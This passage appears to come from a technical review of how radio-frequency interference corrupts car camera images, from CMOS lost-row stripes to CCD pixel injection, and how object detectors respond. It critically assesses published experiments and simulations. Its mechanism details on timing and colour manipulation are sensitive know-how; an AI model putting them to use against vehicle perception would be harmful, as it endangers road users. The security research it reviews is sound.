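The researchers compared the imitations with the attacked pictures using the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The imitations scored about 0.9 on average, roughly the same as two clean photographs of the same image. Pictures with rows deleted at random scored only about 0.5. Some agreement was expected, because the researchers chose which rows to delete by looking at the attacked pictures. But deleting rows would not have reproduced those pictures so closely if the interference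 had damaged them in a very different way.

In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) obtained similar stripes outdoors with a camera on a bridge above a road, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on filming a monitor. They took their explanation of the stripes from *GlitchHiker* and did not retest it.

### Whether a car's image processor would do the same

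Zhang, Cheung and colleagues tested four sensor models, but connected each of them to a Raspberry Pi. Because the receiver determines how damaged rows are handled, their results provide little evidence about other processors. However, all eight camera systems in *GlitchHiker* showed both stripes and stitching, so other processors must handle damaged rows with much the same result.

Chips made for cars can respond differently. In a group of processors that includes the automotive TDA4VEN-Q1, the camera receiver by default stops processing the frame and halts the stream when a row has a checksum error (Texas Instruments, 2024). Another group of automotive chips has the same default (Texas Instruments, 2022). On such a processor, interference could leave the car without a picture instead of giving it one with false colours. That would still be dangerous if it lasted, but the driving software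 should detect a missing picture more easily than a stripe.

The 2024 manual also describes a different response, in which the receiver continues with the frame after a checksum error and stops it only if the error is in a packet's header. A stripe could then appear if the receiver removed the damaged row, but not if it kept the row in place. In *TDA4VEN CSI-RX packet error detection conditions*, a question on the company's support forum, a user apparently still received images while the chip was reporting checksum errors. This is weak evidence from one user, but it suggests that the chip doesn't always stop the stream in practice.

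In cars that use a proprietary format on the long camera cable, another chip converts the data back to MIPI CSI-2 before they reach the processor, and this chip may also respond to errors. The standard response of one such chip is to flag the error and cut the frame short (Texas Instruments, 2017). When the chip recovers, it sends a new start marker, so the processor can recognise the earlier data as suspect and discard them.

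Microchip's *Error Detection* lists rows that arrive out of sequence among the errors its receiver monitors, so the receiver could detect a missing row if the sensor numbers its rows. AMD's *Interrupt Status Register* describes an error flag that the receiver sets at the end of any frame with data that failed the checksum. These checks help only if later software acts on them. The Raspberry Pi's receiver also set an error flag, but its ISP processed the frame anyway.

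The lost-row explanation is therefore well supported for the Raspberry Pi and plausible for the other cameras that showed stripes, but it can't be assumed for every self-driving car. An engineer could check whether it holds for a particular car without radio equipment, by corrupting one row of test data on the camera link and looking at what the driving software receives.

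## How interference changes individual pixel values

Interference can also alter a picture without destroying any rows. If the voltage it induces is added to a pixel's signal before or during conversion to a number, the sensor outputs the combined effect of light and interference as the pixel's value, and the data link transmits that value without error.

The checksum doesn't reveal the change, because the sensor calculates it after the conversion. In the earlier example, a row had the values 12, 7 and 30 and a checksum of 49. When a flipped bit on the cable turned the 7 into 71, the receiver's total of 113 no longer matched. If interference turns the 7 into 71 inside the sensor, the sensor calculates a checksum of 113. The receiver gets the same total and accepts the row. A cryptographic signature wouldn't help either, since the sensor would sign the altered values.

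### Why CCD sensors allow control of single pixels

A CCD sensor measures each pixel at a different moment because all its charges pass through a single measuring unit. If a sensor has a million pixels and takes 30 pictures a second, each measurement lasts about 33 nanoseconds. An attacker who can vary the injected signal that quickly can brighten one pixel without changing its neighbour.

Köhler and colleagues describe the brightness Y of an attacked pixel as

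Y = α(C_l + C_m)

where C_l is the charge produced by light, C_m is the charge added by interference, and α is the gain of the amplifier. If light contributes 20 units, interference adds 5 and the gain is 4, the pixel reads 100 instead of 80. A camera raises its gain in dim light, which also strengthens the interference. But a pixel that has reached the converter's maximum can't get any brighter. At the highest gain the attack had less effect than at a slightly lower one, because amplified noise had already pushed some pixels to the maximum.

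Researchers tested two CCD cameras in a shielded box, with a transmitter limited to 100 milliwatts. From 3 centimetres away, they added a conference banner to a dark picture from an industrial camera, clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the text. At 50 centimetres, the longest distance they tested, the signal was too weak to distort the picture much.

The researchers also tried to disrupt barcode scanning, a common use of CCD cameras in warehouses. The camera viewed a lit cardboard box with two barcodes while an antenna 3 centimetres away transmitted random noise. For each camera setting, they compared 500 normal frames with 500 attacked ones. With adequate exposure, the software read the barcodes in more than 99% of normal frames. Under the setting most favourable to the attack, this fell to 1% of attacked frames, although a person would barely notice the noise.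 Longer exposures weakened the effect because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background.

An attacker can disrupt a barcode without controlling where the noise appears. But if the attacker injects a picture without aligning the signal with the readout, the picture appears at a random position with unpredictable colours, and may be split between two frames.

### Injecting chosen pictures into CCD cameras

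Ren, Jiang and colleagues, in *GhostShot* (2025), achieved much closer control. They timed their signal using the camera's radio emissions and injected greyscale and colour pictures under normal lighting. They could also darken pixels, which Köhler and colleagues had thought impossible. In one test, they injected lettering with an average brightness of 120 out of 255 onto a background that averaged 181.

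Interference can darken a pixel because it is a wave, which the converter samples once per pixel. A crest raises the pixel's value, and a trough lowers it. When a converter samples a fast wave at regular intervals, the samples can trace out a much slower wave, an effect called aliasing. In a picture, the slow wave appears as alternating light and dark stripes. The researchers replaced the stripes with shapes of their choice by varying the strength and phase of the signal.

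The colours come from the Bayer mosaic, in which each row alternates between two colours. If crests fall on the red pixels of a row and troughs on the green ones, the interference raises the red values and lowers the green ones. In a grey area where both are 120, a disturbance of 40 units would change them to 160 and 80, giving the row a red tint. Ren and colleagues could choose any hue in this way, but they couldn't control how pale or vivid it was.

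In tests of 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original metal cases, colour injection worked on all 15, but the results list a working greyscale signal for only ten: all nine cameras with analogue output and one of the six with digital output. The attack could also brighten pixels more on the analogue cameras, by 114 to 156 steps out of 255, compared with 41 to 103 on the digital cameras.

Most of the demonstrations used a distance of 7 centimetres, with the camera facing a monitor. On one camera, the researchers measured the effect out to 60 centimetres and found that it weakened with distance. A directional antenna extended the range to 1 metre, about three times the longest distance reported for the CMOS cameras discussed earlier.

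In the test closest to driving, the researchers injected pictures of cars and people into 60 dark scenes. Three object detectors recognised the injected cars in 97% to 100% of cases and the injected people in every case. However, dark scenes favour the attack because a bright injected picture stands out. Against a nearly white background, the attack could only darken pixels.

In other tests, the researchers added false fires to some images and concealed real ones in others. The accuracy of two fire-detection models, each tested on two sets of images, fell from 77–83% to 15–21%. More than ten QR-code scanning systems also read the injected codes correctly.

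People also had trouble recognising manipulated traffic images. In one study, 40 participants missed 55% of them and wrongly flagged 29% of the genuine ones. A person watching a camera feed would therefore be an unreliable safeguard, although continuous video gives more clues than a single picture in a questionnaire.

*MagShadow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concerns the use of electromagnetic injection to produce adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues group it with the two CCD studies above as an attack that can inject arbitrary patterns. They do not describe where the signal enters the camera or which recognition task the attack targets, so their account adds no evidence about cars.

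### Coloured bands on a CMOS sensor

CMOS sensors are harder to control because their pixels do not all pass through one converter. Jiang, Long and colleagues point out that a CMOS sensor can have thousands of converters, so an attacker would have to influence many of them to change pixel values. In common designs, these converters process a whole row at once, so a burst of interference is more likely to affect the entire row than a single pixel.

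In 2021, Köhler and colleagues found no effect on two CMOS cameras from 3 centimetres away. This is only weak evidence that CMOS sensors are immune, because the researchers used little power and changed the frequency in steps that could have missed a narrow sensitive range. Ren and colleagues also reported that they had seen nothing like their CCD results in CMOS cameras.

In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an antenna close to the cable of a Raspberry Pi camera could produce translucent red, green and blue bands across the picture. The bands appeared only under specific signal conditions, and their spacing changed with the modulation, the slower variation that the researchers imposed on the radio wave.

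They consider it "highly likely" that the signal acts directly on the sensor's pixels, mainly because the camera lost no data packets, whereas the purple stripes described earlier require lost rows. The spacing of the bands also suggests that the signal enters before the data reach the link. Faster modulation produced bands further apart, although it would normally produce more bands, closer together. Aliasing could explain this, because a wave can appear slower as its frequency approaches the sensor's sampling rate.

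The researchers did not trace the signal inside the sensor and left the electronic mechanism for future work. The Raspberry Pi's camera cable carries the sensor's power as well as its data, so the interference could have disturbed the supply voltage and changed the pixel values indirectly. Measuring the supply voltage while the bands appear would help show whether this happened.

Altered values occur on more than one sensor model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded abnormal values from covered pixels on four CMOS models. On average, the highest value in a picture rose from about 50 to 680, while the median rose only from 16 to 18, so most pixels changed little and a few became very bright. Either interference with the analogue signal or bit errors on the cable could cause this. In a ten-bit value, a single flipped bit can turn 16 into 528. The receiver is supposed to discard rows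 with such errors, but the covered pixels alone don't show whether the damage occurred in the analogue signal or on the cable.

### How the bands affect object detectors

To measure the effect on recognition, Zhang, Wang and colleagues displayed 93 urban scenes on a screen and photographed them with and without the bands. They labelled the people, vehicles and traffic lights by hand, then ran six detectors on the pictures. Four were from the YOLO family, whose models find objects in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, a network that relates all parts of the image to one another.

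| Detector | Recall, normal | Recall, attacked | mAP50, normal | mAP50, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 0.719 | 0.513 | 0.775 | 0.632 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| YOLO11n | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.774 | 0.647 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.793 |
| DETR | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.657 |

The attacks mainly made the YOLO models miss more objects. On average, the models found about 74 of every 100 objects in the normal pictures and 56 in the attacked ones. YOLOv8n's precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810, so a larger share of the boxes it drew were correct even though it missed more objects. A system that monitored only precision could fail to detect this failure.

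Faster R-CNN and DETR lost much less recall than the YOLO models, but this doesn't prove that their designs are more robust. The YOLO models were all the smallest versions, and larger ones might have lost less. Faster R-CNN and DETR also had much lower precision on normal images, at 0.501 and 0.307, which suggests that they used a lower confidence cut-off. With a low cut-off, a detection can lose some confidence and still count. mAP50 depends less on the cut-off, and Faster R-CNN and DETR also lost less of it than the YOLO models did. The test used only 93 scenes and gave no error ranges, so Faster R-CNN's small drop of 0.039 could partly be due to chance.

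### Patterns injected through the power supply

Later work on wired attacks also shows that regular patterns can occur with CMOS cameras. *CamPI* (2026) describes an attack that injects signals into a camera's power supply. It worked on all six cameras tested, four of them CMOS. By adjusting the signal, the researchers produced stripes and finer patterns that disrupted image classification. But the attack needs a connection to the power line, and two of the four CMOS cameras were the same model. The CMOS models also appear to be security cameras with analogue video output. If so, the interference could have entered after the image left the sensor, at a stage that a car's digital camera doesn't have.

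Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *PowerRadio*, sent interference through a building's ground wires and produced stripes in a surveillance camera's pictures. They report a range of up to 15 metres for image sensors and microphones. The wiring carried the signal most of the way, so this distance is weak evidence of the range of a transmitter beside a road.

### Which results apply to cars

The CCD experiments give no good reason to expect that an attacker could insert a realistic pedestrian or vehicle into the image from a car's CMOS camera. Their detection rates and 1-metre range don't apply to CMOS cameras either, because the experiments depend on measuring pixels one at a time. The barcode result is also a poor guide, because it involved a CCD sensor and a different recognition task.

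The rainbow study is more relevant because it used the same general type of sensor as car cameras and tested street scenes. It shows that interference can change colours on at least one CMOS camera and make detectors miss objects without destroying rows of pixels. It doesn't show that an attacker can choose which object disappears, or that the effect occurs in a shielded vehicle camera or from several metres away. In their survey of research up to August 2025, Jiang, Long and colleagues list only one attack on vehicle cameras, which targets the digital link.

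If the same effect occurs in a car, the error checks in automotive receivers would not protect against it. Even a chip that stops the stream after a checksum error would still pass the coloured bands to the driving software as a valid picture.

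## What object detectors do with images attacked in the laboratory

Stripes and coloured bands endanger a car only if they change what its recognition software detects. To test this, researchers have disturbed real cameras with radio signals and run object detectors on the resulting pictures. The first large test on driving scenes was in 2023. Later tests added newer detectors, outdoor scenes and more stripes. All of these tests used general-purpose research detectors rather than the software of an actual self-driving car.

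### The first driving test

Jiang, Ji and colleagues showed 100 pictures from BDD100K on a monitor and photographed them with a Raspberry Pi camera and two dashboard cameras. The interference put one coloured stripe in each picture, and the researchers varied the stripe's position and width. They ran three versions of YOLO and one of Faster R-CNN, and compared each detector's boxes before and after the attack. They counted an attack as successful if at least one object disappeared, appeared or got a different label.

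| Detector | Any success | An object hidden | A false object created | An object altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |
| Average | 90.1% | 77.2% | 60.0% | 27.8% |

One picture can contain several kinds of error, so the last three columns add up to more than the first. The choice of camera made almost no difference, with average success rates between 89.7% and 90.6%. In the published examples, a stripe made detectors miss every object in one street scene, detect a nonexistent person in another and classify cars as a train.

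The researchers also mounted one of the dashboard cameras in a vehicle and attached a small transmitter to the back of the camera. Faster R-CNN then missed cars, reported a person and a train that weren't there, and labelled one car as a truck and another as a boat. The test shows that these errors can occur with a camera installed in a car, but the researchers give no success rate.

The newest of the four detectors dates from 2020, so these percentages are a historical baseline. They are also easy to misread because of how the researchers defined success.

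### What the success rate counts

The success rate is the share of pictures in which at least one object changes, so a picture with more objects gives an attack more chances to succeed. Suppose a street scene contains ten objects, and each has an independent 30% chance of changing. The chance that none changes is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The attack would therefore succeed in about 97% of such pictures, although on average seven of the ten objects would be unaffected.

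The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the chance of change for each object. With ten objects per picture, YOLOv3's rate of 82.7% corresponds to a 16% chance per object, Faster R-CNN's 98.5% to 34%, and the average altering rate of 27.8% to about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, because the number of objects varies, one stripe can affect several neighbouring objects together, and false objects can appear anywhere. But they show how a detector with a rate above 90% could still find most of the traffic.

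A measure this close to its maximum is also of little use for assessing stronger attacks. When Jiang, Ji and colleagues increased the number of stripes from one to ten, the success rate in their example rose only from 93.1% to 97.3%. The extra stripes may have hidden many more objects, but each picture can count as a success only once.

Small shifts in position can also add to the count. The researchers treated two boxes as the same object if their IoU was above 0.5. Lost rows move the lower part of a picture upwards, so a distant car whose box is 10 pixels high might move up by 4 pixels. The old and new boxes would share 6 pixels of height out of a combined 14, an IoU of 0.43. The researchers would therefore count one car as vanished and another as new, even though the detector found the same car in almost the same place. They kept their bursts short to limit the number of lost rows, so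 this probably affected only small objects.

### The missing comparison with normal photographs

Two photographs of the same scene differ even without interference, because noise and exposure vary slightly. An object whose confidence is just above the detector's cut-off in one picture can fall just below it in the next. If each of ten objects had an independent 5% chance of changing in this way, and any change counted as a successful attack, 40% of picture pairs would meet that criterion with the transmitter switched off.

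Researchers can measure this effect by photographing each scene twice without interference and applying the same success rule to the two pictures. Jiang, Ji and colleagues don't report this measurement. Their data set includes normal versions of attacked pictures, but a single normal picture can't show how much two normal pictures differ. The part of the 82.7% to 98.5% that comes from ordinary variation is therefore unknown.

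Zhang, Cheung and colleagues took two normal photographs of each picture when they tested their simulation. After processing, the two photographs scored only 0.87 out of 1 on the structural similarity index. The researchers used the pairs to compare pixels and did not report how often a detector's output differed between the two photographs.

The experiment nevertheless gives good evidence that the interference itself causes errors. The researchers displayed 100 pictures from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and attacked the camera until the pictures contained an average of 3, 6 or 15 stripes. They then ran 11 detectors, including several versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and models based on transformers. mAP50 fell as the number of stripes rose. Models that trace the outline of each object showed the same decline.

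Ordinary variation between photographs would not increase with the number of stripes. The missing comparison therefore casts doubt on the size of the 2023 success rates, but little doubt on whether the effect exists.

### Photographs of a real street

A monitor is a convenient substitute for a street, but it adds its own distortions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) put a camera on a bridge above a road and took 94 pairs of photographs, each with one normal and one attacked image taken in quick succession. At least three people labelled the persons, cars, trucks and buses in each picture, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers also used 85 pairs from the *GlitchHiker* data set to compare the street with the monitor.

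The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and Co-DETR, a transformer model that was then among the most accurate detectors. The table gives the results for the publicly available versions. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) over a range of overlap thresholds, in per cent, and are not directly comparable with mAP50. For the last column, the researchers removed by hand the errors that they did not attribute to the attack, then counted the attacked pictures with at least one remaining missed or false object.

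| Detector | Scenes | mAP, normal | mAP, attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Street | 16.0 | 10.9 | 65.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Monitor | 25.4 | 16.0 | 76.7% |
| YOLOv8 | Street | 26.9 | 21.0 | 85.2% |
| YOLOv8 | Monitor | 28.5 | 26.8 | 86.7% |
| Co-DETR | Street | 31.6 | 26.8 | 41.5% |
| Co-DETR | Monitor | 32.4 | 31.8 | 34.0% |

The attack's success rate can be high even when a detector's mAP falls slightly. With YOLOv8, the attack succeeded in 86.7% of the monitor pictures, but mAP fell by only 1.7 points.

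The street pictures also show that the monitor didn't simply exaggerate the effect. YOLOv8 and Co-DETR lost more mAP on the real street than on the monitor, while Faster R-CNN lost less. However, all three models scored poorly even on normal pictures. The camera looked down from a height at which people and cars appeared small, and when a detector already misses most objects, an attack has few correct detections to remove. Nearby traffic appears larger and from a more familiar angle to a camera on a car.

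On the street, the researchers attributed far more missed objects than false ones to the attack, 348 compared with 65 across the three models. Most of the missed objects were cars. The exception was Faster R-CNN on the monitor pictures, where it produced 63 false objects and missed 23. The same detector had the highest rate of false objects in the 2023 test, so whether an attack mainly hides objects or creates false ones appears to depend on the detector as well as on the attack.

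### How training on the scene changed the results

The researchers then trained the three models further on the normal pictures from each set. This sharply raised the models' scores on normal pictures, but the attack lowered those scores by very different amounts. YOLOv8 fell from 68.0 to 31.1 on one set and from 81.9 to 37.3 on the other. Co-DETR fell only from 90.3 to 88.4 and from 89.1 to 87.7. Faster R-CNN was in between.

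Further training lowered the attack's success rate against YOLOv8 on the street pictures from 85.2% to 59.6%, but the attack now reduced the model's mAP by at least 37 points, compared with about 6 before. The model also reported 34 trucks that did not exist. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that it mistook large areas of false colour for parts of a truck.

The researchers attribute Co-DETR's resilience to its transformer design. After Co-DETR was trained, the attack succeeded against it in only 5.3% of the street pictures, or 5 out of 94. The rates for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 equal 26 and 56 out of 94, so the researchers tested all the street scenes, and they mention no separate set for training. Co-DETR had therefore probably seen an almost identical normal version of each attacked picture, and may have recognised the scene. A car constantly meets new scenes, so its detector wouldn't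 have this advantage.

The results before training avoid this problem and still favour Co-DETR, though less clearly. Attacks had the lowest success rates against it, at 41.5% and 34.0%, but it lost almost as much mAP on the street as the other two models. Other tests don't support a general rule that transformers resist these attacks. In the experiment with 3, 6 and 15 stripes, the transformer models' performance declined along with that of the rest.

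### What is known about newer detectors

Detectors have improved considerably since 2023, and there is some evidence of how physical attacks affect newer ones. YOLO11n, released in 2024, missed more objects when Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the rainbow bands described earlier. In September 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues described 90 attacked street pictures that they had checked with Co-DETR, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv12, a model from 2025. In each picture, at least one of the three detectors missed a person or vehicle, reported a false one or mislabelled an object.

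Pictures had to cause an error to be included in the set, so the fact that all of them did doesn't show that the attack always succeeds. A set of 90 pictures could have come from attacking 90 and causing an error with every one, or from attacking 900 and keeping the 90 that caused errors, which would be a success rate of 10%.

The condition also doesn't identify which detector failed. Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, could have made an error in every picture while YOLOv12 made very few. Together with the YOLO11n result, the set is reasonable evidence that recent detectors can still fail, but it gives no failure rate for any of them. The researchers collected the pictures to train software that recognises attacks, so selecting clear examples makes sense.

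Researchers could measure a useful failure rate by attacking a set of pictures chosen in advance and reporting every result, including those in which nothing changed. Engineers would learn more from the share of nearby vehicles and pedestrians that each detector missed than from the share of pictures with any error.

### Traffic lights and signs

There is very little direct evidence about traffic lights. Jiang, Ji and colleagues published one picture in which Faster R-CNN labelled a traffic light as a stop sign after a real attack on the camera. They had first searched in simulation for stripes that would cause an error, then reproduced those stripes with the transmitter. The picture shows that such an error is possible under ideal conditions, but they don't report a success rate or the number of failed attempts.

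Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled traffic lights in their 93 scenes but combined the results for lights, people and vehicles. The results therefore don't show whether the detectors missed more lights or fewer. They also don't show whether software would read a red light as green, because the detectors only had to find the lights, not identify their colour.

None of these experiments reports how often an attack makes a detector miss or misread a road sign. The street study from 2024 labelled only people and three kinds of vehicle, and the set of 90 pictures covers people and vehicles. Some pictures in BDD100K and COCO contain signs, but the published results don't separate signs from other objects. The experiments also include no example of a detector reading one speed limit as another. Detectors trained on COCO couldn't make that error, because their only road sign category is the stop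 sign.

This error might not be easy to cause, because of how stripes change a picture. Many speed limit signs have black digits on a white background. Inside a stripe, the white may turn pinkish but the black stays dark, so the digits remain legible. Losing a few rows would make a 3 slightly shorter but hardly turn it into an 8. However, neural networks sometimes fail on pictures that people can read easily, so only a test could settle the question.

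### Random errors and chosen errors

The 2023 success rates include any change to any object, but an attacker who wants a car to misread a particular sign needs one specific error. Assuming ten objects per picture, the altering rate was equivalent to about 3% per object. Only some of those changes would produce the label the attacker wanted, so an untimed stripe would rarely produce it by chance.

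To cause a particular error, the attacker has to choose a suitable stripe. Besides the traffic light example, Jiang, Ji and colleagues show a detector missing a chosen truck and detecting a person who isn't there. In all three cases the real attack gave the same detection as the simulation, but they describe these results as preliminary. Outside the laboratory, the attacker would have to work out suitable stripes in real time, in addition to overcoming the problems of timing and of seeing the camera's output described earlier.

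*CamPI*, which describes a wired attack through a camera's power supply, reports that forcing a chosen wrong label worked best when the true and false categories were closely related. Two speed limit signs might therefore be easier to confuse than a stop sign and a truck. But the paper's examples are everyday objects rather than road signs. The wired attack also allows much finer patterns than lost rows do, and an attacker with a radio transmitter has less control over the pattern.

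Most of the evidence for sign errors comes from attacks that use light. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack in which an LED near a sign flickers too fast for people to notice. Because a CMOS camera exposes its rows one after another, the flicker appears in the picture as coloured stripes across the sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack designed to produce particular wrong labels. Its success rate averaged over 90% in almost all the camera positions tested, and the experiments included drives past a sign at 10 and 30 kilometres per hour.

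Even when an attack uses light, the wrong label can be hard to predict. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports tests with an infrared display in front of stop signs and 30 km/h signs, at distances of 5 to 20 metres. A simulation correctly predicted where to place the display, but the most common wrong labels differed from those it predicted. The researchers had not tried to produce particular labels, and they attribute much of the difference to how the real camera recorded the sign's red.

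Results from attacks that shine light on a sign don't carry over to radio attacks. The light pattern stays on the sign as the car approaches, whereas a radio attacker has to keep moving the stripe in the image so that it stays on the sign. A light source also lets the attacker choose the colour and pattern, which isn't possible when radio interference makes the camera lose rows of the image.

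## Simulated attacks on street scenes

Physical experiments on driving scenes have used about 100 pictures at a time, too few to compare a highway in rain with a city street at night. In a study published in April 2025, Liao and colleagues therefore simulated attacks on 10,000 pictures from BDD100K. Their results apply to real attacks only if the simulated stripes resemble real ones.

### How the program makes a stripe

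The program starts from finished colour pictures because BDD100K doesn't contain raw sensor data. It divides each picture into two-by-two blocks and takes one colour value from each pixel, as a Bayer sensor would: red (r) at the upper left, green (g1) at the upper right, a second green (g2) at the lower left and blue (b) at the lower right. Inside a stripe, it replaces each row's values with those of the row below to imitate the loss of one row.

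| Position in the block | Normal value | Value inside a stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left, read as red | r | g2 |
| Upper right, read as green | g1 | b |
| Lower left, read as green | g2 | r |
| Lower right, read as blue | b | g1 |

The lower two positions should receive values from the next block down, but the program uses r and g1 from the same block instead, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar. It then rebuilds the colour image by demosaicing. In the earlier example of a red patch, (200, 40, 30), the four positions become 40, 30, 200 and 40. The two green positions average 115, so the patch turns into the same dark green, (40, 115, 40).

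The rule leaves a grey surface grey because the cameras that took the BDD100K pictures had applied white balance before the program exchanged the colours. In a real attack, white balance probably turns the surface purple, as explained earlier. Unless the program includes a step that Liao and colleagues don't describe, its stripes are fainter on asphalt than real ones, which could make drivable area segmentation look more robust than it is.

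### The pictures and the three models

Liao and colleagues class an attack with 1 to 6 stripes as mild, 7 to 12 as moderate and 13 to 20 as severe. They took these ranges from the physical attacks described earlier, in which Zhang, Cheung and colleagues produced 300 attacked images from 100 COCO pictures. Each picture was attacked at three levels, which averaged 3, 6 and 15 stripes.

The figures for moderate attacks contradict each other, because the average can't be 6 if every picture has at least 7 stripes. If the program chose each number from 7 to 12 equally often, its moderate pictures would average 9.5 stripes, over 50% more than the real ones. The mild and severe levels match the real ones much more closely.

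The researchers sorted the pictures by weather, type of road and time of day, leaving out undefined and very small categories. The same picture can be in the rain, city street and night categories, so the three sets of results are not independent. Within each category, they randomly divided the pictures into four equal groups, one without an attack and one for each severity level. Each group has more than 1,300 pictures for clear weather but only about 185 for rain.

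Liao and colleagues tested HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP, three networks trained on BDD100K images. Each detects vehicles and marks the drivable area in a single pass, which saves computing power in a car. HybridNets builds on EfficientNet, a network designed to need little computation, and A-YOLOM builds on YOLOv8. YOLOP uses a component called spatial pyramid pooling to combine image features at several scales. Earlier research had found this component robust against other attacks, and Liao and colleagues wanted to know whether it would also help against signal injection.

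### How far the scores fell

The table shows how much each score fell relative to normal pictures, averaged over the three models. The score is mAP50 for detection and mIoU for drivable area.

| Condition | Pictures | Detection, mild | Detection, moderate | Detection, severe | Drivable area, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,346 | 13.7% | 41.4% | 65.5% | 12.7% |
| Rainy | 738 | 12.3% | 36.9% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
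| Snowy | 769 | 11.4% | 33.6% | 62.1% | 13.4% |
| Partly cloudy | 738 | 14.0% | 45.4% | 66.5% | 13.0% |
| Overcast | 1,239 | 10.3% | 40.5% | 64.2% | 12.0% |
| Highway | 2,499 | 21.7% | 52.7% | 70.9% | 13.7% |
| City street | 6,112 | 10.3% | 35.8% | 59.3% | 12.5% |
| Residential | 1,253 | 11.8% | 37.8% | 60.9% | 13.0% |
| Night | 3,929 | 14.7% | 39.1% | 63.7% | 11.8% |
| Dawn | 778 | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.1% | 12.1% |
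| Daytime | 5,258 | 13.1% | 39.8% | 62.7% | 13.1% |

Severe attacks cut detection scores by 56% to 71% and drivable area scores by 11% to 14%. In clear weather, HybridNets' mAP50 fell from 0.755 on normal images to 0.647, 0.439 and 0.250 as the attack grew stronger. The total drop is 0.505, or 67% of the starting score. Liao and colleagues report the absolute drop, 50.50%, in their text but use relative drops in their summary tables, so their figures can seem inconsistent.

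An mAP50 of 0.250 doesn't show how many vehicles a car would miss in practice. A detector would score 0.25 if it found a quarter of the vehicles without any false boxes, or if it found half of them and every second box was false. The evaluation also included every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, which is a usual setting for calculating mAP50 but far lower than a car would use.

The drivable area scores look much more robust, partly because of how mIoU is calculated. For HybridNets in clear weather, mIoU fell 13% under severe attack, from 0.908 to 0.790. If this is the average of two classes, road and everything else, the score for the road alone could have fallen further. For example, if the score for everything else fell from 0.97 to 0.93, the road score would have fallen from about 0.85 to 0.65, or 23%. Even a small average loss can include dangerous individual errors, such as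 an oncoming lane marked as drivable.

Spatial pyramid pooling gave YOLOP no clear advantage in detection. Its average loss under severe attack was between 63% and 65% in the three groupings, about the same as HybridNets' and slightly more than A-YOLOM's 61% to 62%. YOLOP lost the least in drivable area segmentation under severe attack, but its lead over HybridNets was at most 0.6 percentage points.

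Physical attacks have mostly caused smaller losses than simulated ones. The rainbow bands that Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced in street scenes lowered mAP50 by 5% to 18%, depending on the detector. In the earlier experiment on a bridge, the publicly available detectors lost 15% to 32% of their mAP on the real street. Those tests used different interference patterns, models and scores, so they can't confirm or refute the simulated losses, but they suggest that the figures for severe attacks are closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

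### Why highways fared worst

Detection losses were largest on highways at every severity level. The gap was widest under moderate attack, when models lost about 53% on highways and 36% on city streets. All three models showed the same pattern, and each highway group contained more than 600 pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city streets force the models to learn finer details, which makes them less sensitive to stripes, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that vehicles on highways are often further away and appear smaller, so a single stripe can cover a whole vehicle. Comparing vehicles that appear the same size in the image on both types of road would help separate the two explanations.

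Highway pictures are also slightly harder for the models without an attack, but this can't fully explain the lower highway scores under attack. HybridNets scored 0.741 on normal highway pictures and 0.740 on normal night pictures, but under severe attack its score fell to 0.208 on highways and 0.262 at night.

Some smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Dawn had the smallest loss of any category under mild attack but one of the largest under moderate attack, and each of its groups contained fewer than 200 pictures. Because each severity level used different pictures, an apparent loss also includes any difference in difficulty between the groups. A simulation can easily avoid this problem by applying all three levels to the same picture.

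### Whether snow protects detection

Liao and colleagues' results don't support their claim that snow reduced the attacks' effect on detection in all three models compared with other weather. Under severe attack, the average loss was 62.1% in snow and 56.3% in rain. Under mild attack, it was 11.4% in snow and 10.3% under overcast skies.

Snow had the smallest average loss only under moderate attack, and that result depends on just HybridNets' score of 0.575. The table gives the scores for snow and rain.

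| Model | Snow, normal | Snow, moderate | Loss in snow | Rain, normal | Rain, moderate | Loss in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridNets | 0.777 | 0.575 | 26.0% | 0.800 | 0.501 | 37.4% |
| A-YOLOM | 0.808 | 0.517 | 36.0% | 0.835 | 0.538 | 35.6% |
| YOLOP | 0.761 | 0.467 | 38.6% | 0.782 | 0.486 | 37.9% |

A-YOLOM and YOLOP both lost slightly more in snow than in rain. HybridNets' snow score is also out of line with the rest of the study. In the other ten categories, HybridNets scored 0.03 to 0.05 below A-YOLOM under moderate attack and within about 0.015 of YOLOP. In snow, it scored 0.058 above A-YOLOM and 0.108 above YOLOP.

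The score of 0.575 may contain a wrong digit, since 0.475 would fit the usual pattern. With 0.475, the average loss in snow would be 37.8%, more than the 36.9% in rain. The January 2025 preprint and the published version both give 0.575, and the published average of 33.55% is based on it, so any error arose before the researchers calculated their averages. Settling whether the score is wrong would require the original output.

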